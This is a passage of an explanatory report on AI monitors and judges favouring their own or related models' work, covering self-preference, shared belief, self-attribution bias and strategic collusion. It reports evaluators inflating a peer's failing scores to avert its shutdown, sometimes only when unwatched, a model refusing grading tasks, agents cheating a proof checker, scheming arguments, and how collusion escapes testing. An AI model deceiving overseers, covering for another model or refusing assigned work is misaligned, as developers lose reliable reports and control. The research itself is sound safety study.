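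| A model from the same series (GPT-4o, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge) | 8.9% |
| A model from the same company but another series (GPT-4o, with GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge) | 2.8% |

The second and third rows show that the preference can survive two rounds of training. When one model is trained on the judge's answers and a second is trained on the first model's answers, the judge favours the second model almost as much as one trained directly on the judge's answers. The bias also grew steadily with the share of such answers in the training data, and the researchers found no level below which it vanished.

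The judges couldn't recognise their students' answers when asked. When shown a single answer, they correctly said whether their student had written it between 41% and 53% of the time, which is no better than guessing. They did no better with two answers to compare. But a small classifier that Li and colleagues trained could tell the three students apart 82.4% of the time, so the answers did contain recognisable traces. In a repeat with a newer Gemini model as judge, the GPT-4o and Gemini score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers to remove their distinctive style. Changing only the wording lowered it to 11.2%, but hardly affected the Llama and Gemini score. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) likewise reports that both the style of a response and the data used in a judge's later training influence self-preference.

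So a judge can favour a text for features that it can't report. Li and colleagues' results fit the familiarity explanation better than explicit recognition, although the features they removed include more than perplexity. If a developer uses a different model as the monitor so that no model checks its own work, some of the bias may remain if either model learned from the other's outputs. Li and colleagues found the bias weakest on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics, and stronger on programming and writing.

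### Shared belief

Panickssery and colleagues had suggested testing their recognition hypothesis on individual texts by altering a text so that the judge no longer recognises it as its own, then checking whether the preference goes away. Mahbub and Feng (2025) tried this in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* and found a third mechanism.

Mahbub and Feng used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about stories and magazine articles averaging about 4,200 words. Five models each picked one of four options for every question and gave a short reason. The models then acted as judges. They saw the passage, the question and two answers, one of them their own, and picked the answer they thought was correct. Mahbub and Feng kept only pairs in which exactly one answer was right, and only verdicts that stayed the same when the answers swapped places. When their own answer was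 wrong, judges were much more likely to pick answers that they also identified as their own, with a correlation of 0.63.

In the first experiment, a separate model replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. The judges then recognised their own answers less often and became less likely to choose them when they were wrong. The improvement was modest. Among four additional judges, Mistral Small went from picking the right answer in 26.8% of these cases to 33.5%, and GLM-4.5-Air went from 60.6% to 63.9%.

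The synonyms might have made the answers worse, which would also lower the judge's preference for them. To check this, Mahbub and Feng showed the same altered answers to judges that hadn't written the originals, and those judges changed their preferences much less. They also paid 30 people to compare 500 answers before and after the change, who saw no difference in quality.

The evidence that the synonyms worked by disrupting recognition is weaker. Mistral Small improved the most of the four additional judges, but its self-recognition barely changed, from 8.3% to 7.1%. In a follow-up on short programs, the researchers had another model rewrite the judge's code in a different style without changing what it did. The rewriting raised Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 22.7% to 54.5% when it compared its own faulty programs with correct ones by GPT-3.5 Turbo, but its self-recognition stayed at about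 14%. These percentages are consistent with a sample of only about 22 programs. The rewriting presumably made the judge's code less familiar as well as less recognisable, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

In the second experiment, Mahbub and Feng had the judge paraphrase the rival's answer, keeping its meaning, so that both answers were in the judge's own style. Self-preference rose, and the judges also became better at identifying their own answers. Mahbub and Feng had expected self-preference to fall further, because removing the difference in style should make it harder for the judge to find its own answer.

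They think the judge fell back on what the answers claimed. Suppose a question asks why a character leaves his village, and a model wrongly concludes that he was afraid. When the same model later judges its answer against one that says he was ashamed, it reads the same story and is likely to draw the same conclusion, so its own answer looks correct. Mahbub and Feng call this shared belief. It also explains how a judge can identify its own answer without clues from the style, since it can pick the one it would have given.

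This explains well why the preference survives the loss of stylistic differences. Why it should grow stronger is less clear, since the judge previously had both style and belief to go on. The paraphrase may have damaged the rival's answer, because a model may weaken an argument it disagrees with when rewriting it. The human raters compared answers with and without synonyms, so their verdict doesn't settle whether the paraphrases were as good as the originals.

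In another experiment, Mahbub and Feng tested whether a judge's belief about the right answer outweighs its preference for its own style. They paired the rival's correct option with a reason the judge had written, and the judge's wrong option with a reason the rival had written. The three stronger models, DeepSeek-V3 and two versions of Llama 4, became more likely to choose the correct option when it came with their own reasoning. The two smaller models became more likely to stick with their original mistake. So in stronger models, a familiar explanation can sometimes override belief. But stronger models also write more persuasive explanations, and the experiment didn't control for persuasiveness.

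A judge that would itself answer that the character was afraid should accept that answer from any source, so shared belief isn't really a bias towards oneself. Roytburg and colleagues found something close to this when they reran this kind of test on QuALITY questions. Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers a 35.3% chance of being right, only 6.5 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Two smaller models rated their own wrong answers slightly lower than those of other models.

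A monitor that shares a model's mistaken belief will miss the errors that follow from it. If both copies in the opening case assume that n will always be small, the patch will look fine to the second copy, regardless of who wrote it or in what style. Mahbub and Feng argue that disguising the work could not fully remove this effect, because a judge has to rely on its own beliefs about what is correct. They suggest instead trying to keep judges from relying on those beliefs too heavily.

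### Commitment

The fourth mechanism is self-attribution bias, in which a model rates the same action more favourably when the conversation presents it as the model's own. Khullar and colleagues tested this on ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI by holding the action fixed and changing where it appeared.

In the baseline, the user pastes a code patch into a new conversation and asks for a rating. In a second version, the patch appears as the model's own earlier message, and the user asks for a rating. In a third, the model writes the patch and rates it in a single response. Khullar and colleagues also varied who had actually written the patch. They call a test on-policy when the model rates outputs it has just produced, and off-policy when the outputs come from elsewhere.

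In a test of code correctness ratings, models wrote patches for issues from the SWE-bench benchmark, and the project's tests showed which ones worked. The raters' accuracy was measured by AUROC, the chance that a working patch scores higher than a broken one, which is 0.5 for a rater that guesses. AUROC fell from 0.99 in the baseline to 0.92 when the patch appeared as the model's earlier message, and to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated it in one response. At 0.89, the rater put the broken patch ahead in about 11 of 100 comparisons, up from 1 in the baseline.

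The fivefold rise in approvals came from the separate test on insecure patches. Approvals rose most when the patch appeared as an earlier message. The test included only patches in which the planted comments had worked, so it doesn't show how often an agent would write such a patch.

In a simulated office, a model with access to company email could forward confidential documents to outsiders. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of doing so at 9 or 10 out of 10 in the baseline, but at 0 when the conversation presented the action as its own. Shifts in the other direction were five to ten times less common.

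#### Whether the model has to be the real author

In the coding tests, presenting a patch as the rater's own had a much smaller effect when another model had written it, and the AUROC stayed at 0.99 in both self-attributed versions. That comparison has a flaw, because GPT-5 rated its own code and Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's, so the rater changed along with the author. But Khullar and colleagues also had many pairs of models rate each other's patches, and the inflated ratings occurred mostly when a model rated its own.

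They take this to mean that the models somehow recognise their own answers. If so, commitment depends partly on recognition. The result also suggests that the wording of the request isn't the cause, since bad wording should have raised the ratings of other models' patches too.

The pattern is less consistent outside coding. In 200 prepared scenarios about using a computer, such as dealing with phishing emails, models rated actions as less risky when the conversation presented them as their own, even though they hadn't chosen those actions. But in a test on prepared answers to ethical questions, only three of the ten models were more lenient towards answers presented as their own. The other seven were harsher, by up to 2.4 points (Gemma 3).

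#### Why telling the model has little effect

Khullar and colleagues also pasted insecure patches into new conversations and either told the model that it had written the patch, told it that another model had, or didn't mention the author. The average ratings usually stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. They shifted a lot only when the patch was in one of the model's own turns in the conversation.

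Chae and colleagues found that stated authorship changed judges' average scores by nearly 0.6 points on a seven-point scale, while actual authorship changed them by less than 0.1. Judges gave their own selections of story ingredients an average of 5.16 when the label was true and 4.60 when it named another model. They gave other models' selections 5.09 when these were falsely labelled as the judge's own and 4.52 when the label was true.

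The two results aren't far apart. The 0.6 points is about a tenth of Chae and colleagues' scale, and the half point is a twentieth of the other scale. The tasks also differed. How appealing a set of story ingredients is depends largely on taste, so a label may sway the judge more easily there than when the judge is assessing a security flaw.

#### How commitment differs from self-preference

Self-preference is measured by having a judge choose between texts, or by comparing its ratings of different authors. The texts differ in quality, style and content, and any of these could explain the verdict. Self-attribution bias is measured by having a model rate the same action twice. If a patch gets 3 out of 10 in one conversation and 7 in another, neither the quality of the code nor a liking for its style can explain the difference. Familiarity is slightly harder to rule out, because a passage's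 perplexity also depends on the text before it. Still, position in the conversation can't be the only cause, because ratings shifted a lot for the models' own patches and only a little for other models' patches.

Khullar and colleagues compare the effect to findings in human psychology, where people put more into a failing plan because they started it, or remember an option more fondly because they chose it. They suggest that producing an action acts as a commitment to it, which affects how the model later rates it. Training models to act as coherent agents might encourage this, since a coherent agent doesn't normally disown what it did a moment ago. But this describes the behaviour more than it explains it, and the researchers leave the cause inside the model to future work. They also note that their scenarios were simple and short, so it isn't known how large the effect would be in an agent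 that has been working for hours.

In pairwise grading, Chen and colleagues found that judges showed less harmful self-preference when they reasoned first, although this benefit became inconsistent under Roytburg and colleagues' baseline. Self-attribution bias, by contrast, did not change consistently when Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating the harmfulness of code.

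Both findings could be true, because reasoning may help with one mechanism and not another. A judge that works through a mathematics problem again may find its original mistake and correct the shared belief. In the coding test, the model could usually judge the patch correctly when it saw it in a new conversation, so it didn't lack knowledge that extra reasoning could supply. In some cases the bias weakened as the reasoning got longer. Khullar and colleagues suspect this is because long reasoning makes the conversation less like one in which the model has just acted.

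## What strategic collusion by a monitor would be

Recognition, familiarity, shared belief and commitment can all make a monitor too lenient even if it isn't trying to achieve anything. In strategic collusion, the monitor recognises the fault but reports the work as acceptable to further some aim, and the monitored model either shares that aim or relies on the monitor to cover for it. In the opening case, the second copy would have to notice that nothing limits the size of n and approve the patch anyway because doing so served an aim both copies shared.

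A wrong approval that lacks any one of these conditions is something else, and often something quite ordinary.

### The conditions one at a time

If the second copy never noticed the missing check, it can't have covered it up, whatever its aims, and its approval comes from inability or from one of the biases. But recognition is a matter of degree. A monitor might put the chance of a real bug at 20%, and under OpenAI's rule for code review, a finding that doubtful may not be worth a programmer's time. A monitor that keeps quiet for that reason is doing what its developer asked. A harder case is a monitor that reads carelessly on purpose and so finds nothing, which is a form of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. This could serve the same aim as a cover-up, but the monitor wouldn't be hiding a fault it knew about, so the case falls just outside the definition.

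Now suppose the second copy noticed the bug and didn't approve the patch. If it flagged the bug, it did its job. If it refused to give a verdict, explaining that a flag might get the first copy shut down, it disobeyed its instructions but misled nobody, because the programmer knows the patch hasn't passed review. But some code monitors comment only when they find something, so a programmer will take their silence as a pass. If such a monitor keeps quiet about a bug it is sure of, it has in effect made a false report.

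The second copy might also recognise the bug but approve the patch because of an honest error, without any ulterior aim. Anthropic's monitor made a similar error when it misjudged what users had consented to. A code monitor could mistake the patch for throwaway test code in which memory bugs don't matter.

The shared aim can be ordinary and modest. For example, training might give a coding model a strong tendency to seek accepted patches by rewarding it for them. If the second copy has the same tendency, recognises the bug and approves the patch so that it goes in, that is collusion by this definition, even if neither copy has any further aim. It can also be collusion if the first copy left out the check by accident and the second hides the mistake to serve their shared aim.

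Collusion also requires the monitored model to take part. Suppose the second copy hides the bug because it doesn't want the developer to replace the first copy. The first copy made an honest mistake, has no aims about its own replacement and doesn't expect any help. The second copy has deceived the programmer, but because it acted alone, this is one-sided protection rather than collusion. The difference matters in practice because a model that expects protection can take risks it would otherwise avoid, while a model that doesn't know it is protected will go on behaving as before.

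A model can also rely on a monitor to cover for it when the two don't share an aim, for instance if they trade favours. For this to be collusion, the monitor must still be acting on an aim of its own. A model that merely counts on a monitor's self-preference to get its work through is exploiting a bias rather than colluding.

### What "intends" can mean for a language model

A monitor can intend something in a functional sense if its verdict depends on what it expects the verdict to cause. In the same sense, a chess program moves its queen out of danger because it calculates that leaving the queen there would lose the game, and it would leave the queen there if that would win. Describing a model's aims this way doesn't have to imply that the model is conscious or has feelings.

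Suppose a monitor reviews the same patch twice, and the code is missing a check both times. In the first review, a flag only sends the patch back for repair. In the second, a flag leads to the deletion of the model that wrote it. If the monitor flags the patch the first time and passes it the second, it is responding to the consequence, since the code hasn't changed. A judge with plain self-preference, by contrast, overrates text in its own style whether or not anything depends on the score.

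Some consequences are supposed to affect the verdict, such as the harm a false alarm would cause under OpenAI's rule. A verdict is suspicious when it depends on something the developer never asked the monitor to consider and wouldn't want it to, such as what will happen to the patch's author.

Even then, a single change of verdict could come from a habit rather than an aim. A model might have learned, from fiction or from training meant to make it kind, to score generously whenever a conversation mentions shutting something down. Reversing the rule, so that a high score triggers the deletion, would distinguish the two. A monitor that aims to save the other model would then have to mark it down, while one with a habit of generosity would still mark it up and so bring about the deletion.

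Economists have a similar problem with prices. When two petrol stations raise their prices by the same amount on the same day, they may be colluding, or they may both be paying more for fuel. Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, therefore defines collusion by a scheme of reward and punishment, not by high prices. Each firm keeps its price high because it expects its rivals to keep theirs high if it does, and to retaliate if it doesn't. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, looked for such a scheme in simple pricing programs that learn by trial and error. In their simulations, pairs of programs settled on high prices without communicating. The researchers then forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its own price in response,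 and in more than 95% of cases this retaliation made the original cut unprofitable. High prices alone would not have shown that the programs were using such a scheme. In an earlier simulation that Calvano and colleagues discuss, programs that couldn't punish anyone, because they had no memory of past prices or sales, also ended up with prices above the competitive level, probably because they had failed to learn the best strategy.

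A monitor that passes a related model's bad work is like the second petrol station. A colluding monitor would give the same lenient verdict, but shared training would also produce it without any collusion, just as a rise in the price of crude oil raises all petrol prices together. However, rival firms need the threat of punishment to keep colluding, because each could gain by undercutting the other. Two copies of a model that really share a goal have no such incentive, so they could collude without rewards or punishments.

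It is also far easier to establish what a pricing program would do than what a monitor would do. Calvano and colleagues could look up each program's response to all 225 combinations of previous prices. Harrington observes in *Collusion and Autonomous Pricing Agents* that an algorithm's pricing strategy is written down, whereas a human manager's is hard to know. A monitor is more like the manager in this respect, because although a language model's weights are written down too, a researcher can't look up in them what the model would do and why.

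### Why copies might share an aim

Unlike rival firms, which have to create a common interest, copies of one model might start with one. Carlsmith (2023) gives the reasoning behind this worry in *Scheming AIs*, which examines whether a model might perform well in training to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. He calls this scheming. In the most familiar version, the model behaves well so that training won't change its goals, and hopes to act on them once it is free to.

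In another version, a model works on behalf of a different model. Carlsmith imagines a GPT-6 (hypothetical when he was writing) that cares about something arbitrary, which he calls data structure X. GPT-6 can't escape human control, but a later GPT-8 might. If this way of building and training models tends to produce systems that care about data structure X, GPT-8 will care about it too, without any interference from GPT-6. GPT-6 then has a reason to help GPT-8 escape.

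Carlsmith's two models come from separate training runs, so we can only guess that their goals are similar. Two instances of the same model have identical weights, so any goal that training left in one is also in the other. If the first copy in the opening case left out the size check to create a way into the finished program, the second copy starts with a disposition toward the same goal.

The copies wouldn't necessarily need to communicate. Suppose the first copy is working out whether a reviewer would report the missing check. It can't ask, because instances share no memory. But it can work out what it would do itself if it were the reviewer, and when the reviewer has the same weights, the answer is better evidence than it would be about a stranger. The reviewing copy can reason in the same way about what the author was trying to do. Each could then act on an expectation about the other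 without any message passing between them. (The pricing programs also coordinated without messages, but only after adjusting to each other over hundreds of thousands of rounds. Instances that meet once and remember nothing can't learn to coordinate like that, so any common expectation would have to come from their training.)

This kind of prediction can easily fail, because one instance has been asked to write code and the other to look for faults. Khullar and colleagues found that a single model will approve a patch in one conversation and reject it in another. A copy that predicted its reviewer's verdict from its own inclination while writing could therefore be badly wrong.

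Two copies of a model can also have aims that are worded identically but conflict. Suppose training has given a model the aim of getting a good rating for its own current task. The copy that writes the patch aims for approval from the reviewer, while the copy that reviews the patch can get a good rating by catching the bug. Collusion requires an aim that doesn't depend on which copy is pursuing it, such as more of data structure X, or the "AI empowerment" that Carlsmith mentions as something a model might value no matter which AI got the power.

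### Whether there is any aim to share

Copies with identical weights start with the same aims, if they have any. This doesn't make it likely that they have an aim a cover-up would serve, and Carlsmith's report contains many reasons to doubt that they do.

One requirement is that the aim reach beyond the task at hand. Carlsmith uses the word "episode" for, roughly, the stretch of time over which training pushes a model to do well. For a monitor, that might be a single review. The second copy gains nothing during the review from a hole in somebody's software. The benefit, if there is one, would come later and probably to another instance, so the copy has to care about what happens after the review. It also has to care about a period long enough to include that benefit. Carlsmith gives the example of a model that wants gold coins over the next six months and couldn't escape control for at least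 a year. Such a model has no reason to scheme for an escape, because the opportunity comes too late to matter.

The plan also needs a reasonable chance of success, just as inmates are more likely to plan an escape if the prison's security is weak. Carlsmith points out that most people could use a billion dollars, but few try to build a billion-dollar company, because trying takes a lot of time and money and usually fails. The goal has to be one that more power would help achieve. A model whose only goal is to make one paperclip, and that can already make a dozen, has little reason to wait for a takeover. Scheming also takes extra reasoning, which may lower a model's performance, and training tends to select against that.

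Carlsmith nonetheless estimates a probability of about 25% that a model would scheme if it were goal-directed, somewhat better than humans, aware of its own situation, and trained by the standard methods of the time on long and varied real-world tasks. This is his personal estimate for scheming in general, not for monitors that cover up for other models. He considers several of the stories in which AIs cooperate with each other, or have similar values by default, more speculative than the familiar story or dependent on more specific goals. But these two kinds of story also worry him most among the alternatives to the familiar one.

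Some of these objections are weaker against a cover-up than against a takeover. Carlsmith notes that the case for scheming doesn't need to be as strong when the model gives up little by it, and a monitor gives up very little by making a single wrong approval. A petty aim, like getting patches accepted, also doesn't have to last for months or depend on an escape. The model must still care enough about an outcome outside its own review to misreport what it found. We can't determine from arguments about training whether any current model does, and the most relevant experiments so far have tested this in fictional companies.

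### Evaluators that protected a peer

In spring 2026, Potter and colleagues at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz reported that language models would protect another AI model from shutdown against their instructions, a behavior they called peer-preservation. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, lists seven models that showed it: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, and three models from Chinese companies, GLM-4.7, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. An independent replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, counts eight in the original study and also mentions results for Claude Opus 4.5.

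The setting was a fictional AI company called OpenBrain. In the grading tasks, the model under test had to evaluate another AI agent, its peer, whose work the researchers had designed to fail. In one, the evaluator summarised a year of financial data and gave a grade from A to C under company guidelines. The data showed steady losses, so the correct grade was a C, which meant that the peer would be shut down. In the other, the evaluator scored 20 of the peer's outputs against a benchmark, and the company would retire the peer if the total fell below a threshold. Nobody told the evaluators to protect the peer. They learned about it, and about what a low score would do to it, from documents and records they found during the work.

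Some evaluators raised the peer's failing scores enough to keep it running. According to Kahn, Gemini 3 Flash's written reasoning weighed accurate reporting against protecting its partner. Gemini 3 Pro invented technical justifications for marking wrong answers as correct, after reasoning that this would lift the peer above the threshold. In some cases, evaluators inflated the scores only when they thought nobody was watching.

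Potter and colleagues varied the relationship between the two models by giving the peer a trust score of 9.5 out of 10 (good partner), 5.2 (mixed) or 2.1 (uncooperative) in the collaboration record. Protection was strongest for good partners, but all seven models Kahn lists gave some protection even to uncooperative ones. The researchers subtracted a baseline when they measured score inflation, so ordinary poor grading doesn't count towards their rates. The 97% and 99.7% figures in Kahn's article are for other forms of protection, and he gives no rate for inflated scores.

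Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that her prompts did not stress how important it was for the models to achieve their goals. This matters because Google DeepMind had found a few weeks earlier that models mostly stopped trying to save themselves from shutdown once such language was removed.

#### How well the finding holds up

The replication covered five of the models and confirmed the direction of the effect in most of the scenarios, but the size of the effect was less consistent. Results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. When Potter and colleagues reran Gemini 3 Flash in their own unchanged set-up, their results also differed from the ones they had published, possibly because Google had altered the model.

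The replicators also replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score, and kept the relationship history the same. Across four models, the evaluators protected the human about as much as the AI, with no significant difference. This result counts against the idea that the models were showing loyalty to other AIs, though a modest sample can't prove that the two levels of protection are exactly equal. Reluctance to harm a colleague would explain the result better.

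In a separate test of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models, the smaller ones generally showed more peer-preservation. This is hard to explain as strategy, since more capable models should be better at strategy. The smallest model looked up its history with the peer only about 46% of the time until the replicators added a reminder to the task. They suggest that weaker models may take these actions without malice, though nobody has yet confirmed why they do.

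Song said that her team doesn't know why the models behave as they do. The explanations they consider include role-play, imitation of patterns in the training data, an over-broad idea of harm learned in safety training, and a genuine preference for preserving other models. 최 (Choi), who covered the study for the South Korean news site donga.com, adds the researchers' caveat that peer-preservation is a name for behaviour seen under certain conditions and doesn't mean that the models have feelings or motives of their own.

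#### Which conditions the study meets

In the cases Kahn describes, the recorded reasoning of the two Gemini models is fairly direct evidence that they recognised the faults, because an evaluator that looks for an excuse to mark a wrong answer as right has noticed that the answer is wrong. The evidence is weaker for the other models. The replicators found that Kimi K2.5 registered the conflict with its instructions and gave a reason for its choice in 99% of its cases, but those cases involved a form of protection other than score inflation.

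The evaluators that inflated scores also made false reports. Claude Haiku 4.5 often refused instead to complete tasks that would lead to a peer's shutdown, calling the shutdown unethical and arguing that the peer deserved an appeal. This might frustrate a developer, but they would know that the monitor hadn't done the grading.

There is reasonable evidence that the false reports depended on their consequences, since inflation exceeded the baseline and some models explicitly reasoned about the threshold. The effect of the trust score is weaker evidence, because an evaluator that has read that a colleague is excellent may honestly give its work the benefit of the doubt. It is also unclear whether the models would have given a peer a lower score if that would have saved it, so they may just have a learned habit of generosity around shutdown. Some of the evaluators probably intended, in the functional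 sense, to protect the peer, but the deeper cause is unknown.

The study gives no evidence that the peer shared the evaluator's aim. In the grading tasks, the peer was only a collaboration record and some work prepared in advance, so it could not request, expect or rely on the evaluator's help. 최 reports that some models reasoned that losing a partner would make their work less efficient, but an evaluator can aim to keep its work efficient without the peer sharing that aim. The experiments produced one-sided protection, and the evaluators' similar treatment of human colleagues fits that description.

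They also created a temptation that most monitors don't face. When a code monitor flags a patch, somebody usually fixes the patch, and nobody deletes the model that wrote it. A monitor might behave like these evaluators if it learned that its reports would decide whether a developer retired another model. The study is much weaker evidence about routine reviews, which don't threaten the survival of the model that wrote the work.

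### Agents that reported each other

In September 2026, Google DeepMind published a study with contrary results. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) describes how 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, worked on 71 mathematical problems as if they were researchers at a conference. They could post on a public board, send private messages, read accepted proofs in a shared library, and report bugs. Their instructions told them not to cheat. After the group had properly solved 37 problems, one agent found a weakness in the automatic proof checker. The trick spread, and within about 27 minutes the agents had used it to get the other 34 problems marked as solved.

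About 9% of the agents cheated outright, and another 5% joined in after first following the rules. About 24%, most of those that knew about the cheating, became whistleblowers without being told to. They warned other agents, filed complaints or suggested repairs to the checker. The other 62% never noticed the cheating, as The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* also reports.

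These agents all ran on the same model, so the split is a useful check on the argument about copies. Despite their identical weights, small differences in what each agent had read and done were apparently enough to lead some to cheat and others to report the cheating. A copy in this experiment that counted on other copies to stay silent would have been wrong more often than right.

The reports don't prove that the whistleblowers were honest by disposition. The first agent to submit an accepted proof locked the problem for everyone else, so honest agents were losing problems to cheats and had something to gain from exposing them. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) describes other simulations in which some agents filed false reports to get rid of competitors. But rivalry can't easily explain why one whistleblower in the DeepMind study stopped working until somebody restored the system's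 integrity, or why another left the simulation after filing its report. Both gave up the chance to solve more problems.

The result is compatible with peer-preservation, because the stakes were different. The DeepMind agents couldn't block or penalise each other, and nobody was monitoring the complaints channel in real time, so an agent could report a cheating agent without getting it shut down. Nobody had appointed the agents to review each other's work either, so even those that cheated weren't giving lenient verdicts as monitors.

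The spread of the trick can be explained without a conspiracy. The shared library automatically stored every accepted proof, so agents looking for good methods found fraudulent ones that had worked. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports 17 experiments on how cheating spreads in this way, with 20,111 agents from six frontier models. Cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour through networks of 256 agents, although every agent's instructions forbade it. A warning from an honest agent reduced the cheating, but once the record contained an accepted cheat, most agents still cheated after the warning. Agents working alone with an empty record had no partner or group to protect, but they also cheated when they were told in one sentence how the system accepted work. The cheating agents in the DeepMind study worked alongside others, but they were competing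 for the remaining problems, so any problem one agent took was no longer available to the rest.

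## The threat each one poses

Over many reviews, a biased monitor and a colluding one let different actions through, so they call for different tests and different repairs.

### A hundred unsafe actions

In this example with invented numbers, an unbiased monitor misses 10 of 100 unsafe actions, and a biased monitor misses 20. The developer then adds a second monitor alongside the biased one and blocks any action that either of them flags. The second monitor also misses 20% of unsafe actions, but its mistakes are unrelated to the biased monitor's. It catches 16 of the 20 actions that the biased monitor missed, so 4 get through.

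A colluding monitor that reviews 100 actions it should flag might flag 99 and pass the one that serves an aim it shares with the monitored model. Its measured miss rate would be 1%. A second copy of the monitor with the same aim would pass that action too, so adding it would not lower the miss rate.

A developer who compared these monitors by miss rate would choose the colluding one. But the miss rate counts all 100 actions equally, and the colluding monitor passes the one that matters. Suppose that this action would do H times as much damage as any of the other 99. If the biased monitor's misses fall at random, the expected damage is

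$$0.2 \times (99 + H)$$

The colluding monitor lets through damage of H. The two monitors let through equal damage when H is about 25. Adding the second, independent monitor reduces the 0.2 to 0.04 and the break-even point to about 4. Collusion is therefore the worse threat when one action can do far more harm than the rest, and bias is worse when many unsafe actions are about equally harmful.

Ordinary testing would expose the biased monitor, provided the test presents actions in the same way as the real job does. Given 200 known unsafe actions, it should miss about 40 where an unbiased monitor would miss 20, and a gap that large is unlikely to be chance. The developer would learn very little about the colluding monitor from the same test. If none of the 200 actions serves the shared aim, the monitor misses none of them, and if one does, it misses only that one, which looks like an ordinary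 mistake. Khullar and colleagues also mention a concern from earlier work that scheming monitors might cover for a copy only when they infer that they aren't being evaluated. In that case the test would show no misses even if it included an action that serves the shared aim. This is a hypothesis that their experiments didn't examine.

### Errors that reviewers share

The example makes the contrast look too neat because it treats bias as random noise. Self-attribution, for one, inflates ratings more for broken code than for working code, so the extra leniency falls where a monitor can least afford it. Two reviewers' errors are also rarely independent. If each misses a share p of the unsafe actions, and their errors have a correlation of r, the share that both miss is

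$$p^2 + r\,p\,(1-p)$$

Hossain and colleagues measured such correlations between judges picking the better of two answers. Monitors reviewing actions may behave differently, but the table shows what would happen to the 100 unsafe actions if two monitors each missed 20% of them and their errors were as strongly correlated as the judges' were.

| Whose errors the correlation comes from | Correlation | Actions both monitors miss |
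|---|---|---|
| Fully independent reviewers | 0 | 4 |
| A frontier judge and a small open one | 0.07 | 5 |
| The ten judges of the main test, all small open models | 0.21 | 7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 13 |
| Two copies that make identical mistakes | 1 | 20 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, yet they all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Across all the frontier judges in the study, errors had an average correlation of 0.42 for pairs from different companies and 0.40 for pairs of Google's Gemini models. Pairing a strong judge with a weak one makes their errors more independent, but the weak judge makes more errors. A vote among the three leading models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a panel of eleven that included the small open models.

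According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), adding judges to a panel helps average out their individual errors but can't correct an error that every judge endorses. Judges can all make the same error because they share a belief. The judges in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones.

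A second copy of a biased monitor may be almost as useless as a second copy of a colluding one. But the biased pair's errors still come from blind spots and preferences, and no one has selected those errors for the damage they would do.

### When the verdict becomes a training reward

Training can amplify a judge's bias. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a coding model writes several patches for each task and a judge scores them out of 10, adding a point for code in a familiar style. A careless patch in that style deserves a 6 but scores 7, beating a careful patch in another style that correctly scores 6.5. Training makes the model more likely to write patches like the winner, so the next round contains more code in the familiar style and less careful code. This can happen even if the model hasn't detected the judge's preference and the judge isn't aiming to spread it, because training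 adjusts the model based only on the scores.

Reward models score answers for reinforcement learning. *One Bias After Another* (2026) warns that a reward model that favours the style of the language model it was built from may inflate the rewards of any model that shares that style, regardless of quality. Li and colleagues found a milder form of the effect when they trained small models on the choices GPT-4o and Gemini made between pairs of answers. Each judge favoured the model trained on its own choices, with an average bias score of 5.2%, compared with 23.6% when the small models learned by copying the judges' answers. Training on a judge's choices therefore seems to pass on some of its preferences, but much less than training on its answers does.

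With longer training, the reward can rise while the quality of the work falls. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained against small judges with 1.7 billion weights eventually earned very high rewards from them. A much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, also scored the same work. Its scores fell to a very low level when the training judge gave verdicts without reasoning first, and fell less when the judge reasoned first.

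#### A model that grades itself

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on its own judgments of its work. The model answered school math problems several times each and decided which of its answers were correct, without seeing an answer key. Training then made the accepted answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely. After two rounds, the model accepted 94% of its answers to new problems, up from 72%, but the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

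The self-grading caused this, since when Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the model's acceptance rate did not inflate and its accuracy rose by about three percentage points. The effect did not depend on favouritism, because judges from other companies also became more likely to accept the trained model's wrong answers. In the mildest of three training runs, a Llama judge's acceptance rate for wrong answers rose from 48% to 57% and a Gemma judge's from 76% to 92%. A panel that accepted an answer only if the Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all accepted it passed 44% of the wrong answers before training and 55% after. Zhou's explanation is that a judge without an answer key scores how plausible an answer looks, and training selects for mistakes that look plausible.

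The accuracy was low because Zhou had deliberately suppressed the model's step-by-step reasoning. The gap between the share of answers accepted and the share correct can't exceed the share that are wrong, so a model that makes few mistakes has little room for inflation. When the same kind of model reasoned normally and got most problems right, the gap was only about 9 to 13 points. Even where there is room for the effect, it doesn't always occur. It appeared in three of five runs with a Gemma model. Still, developers who rely on judges because they have no answer key can't easily check how much room there is.

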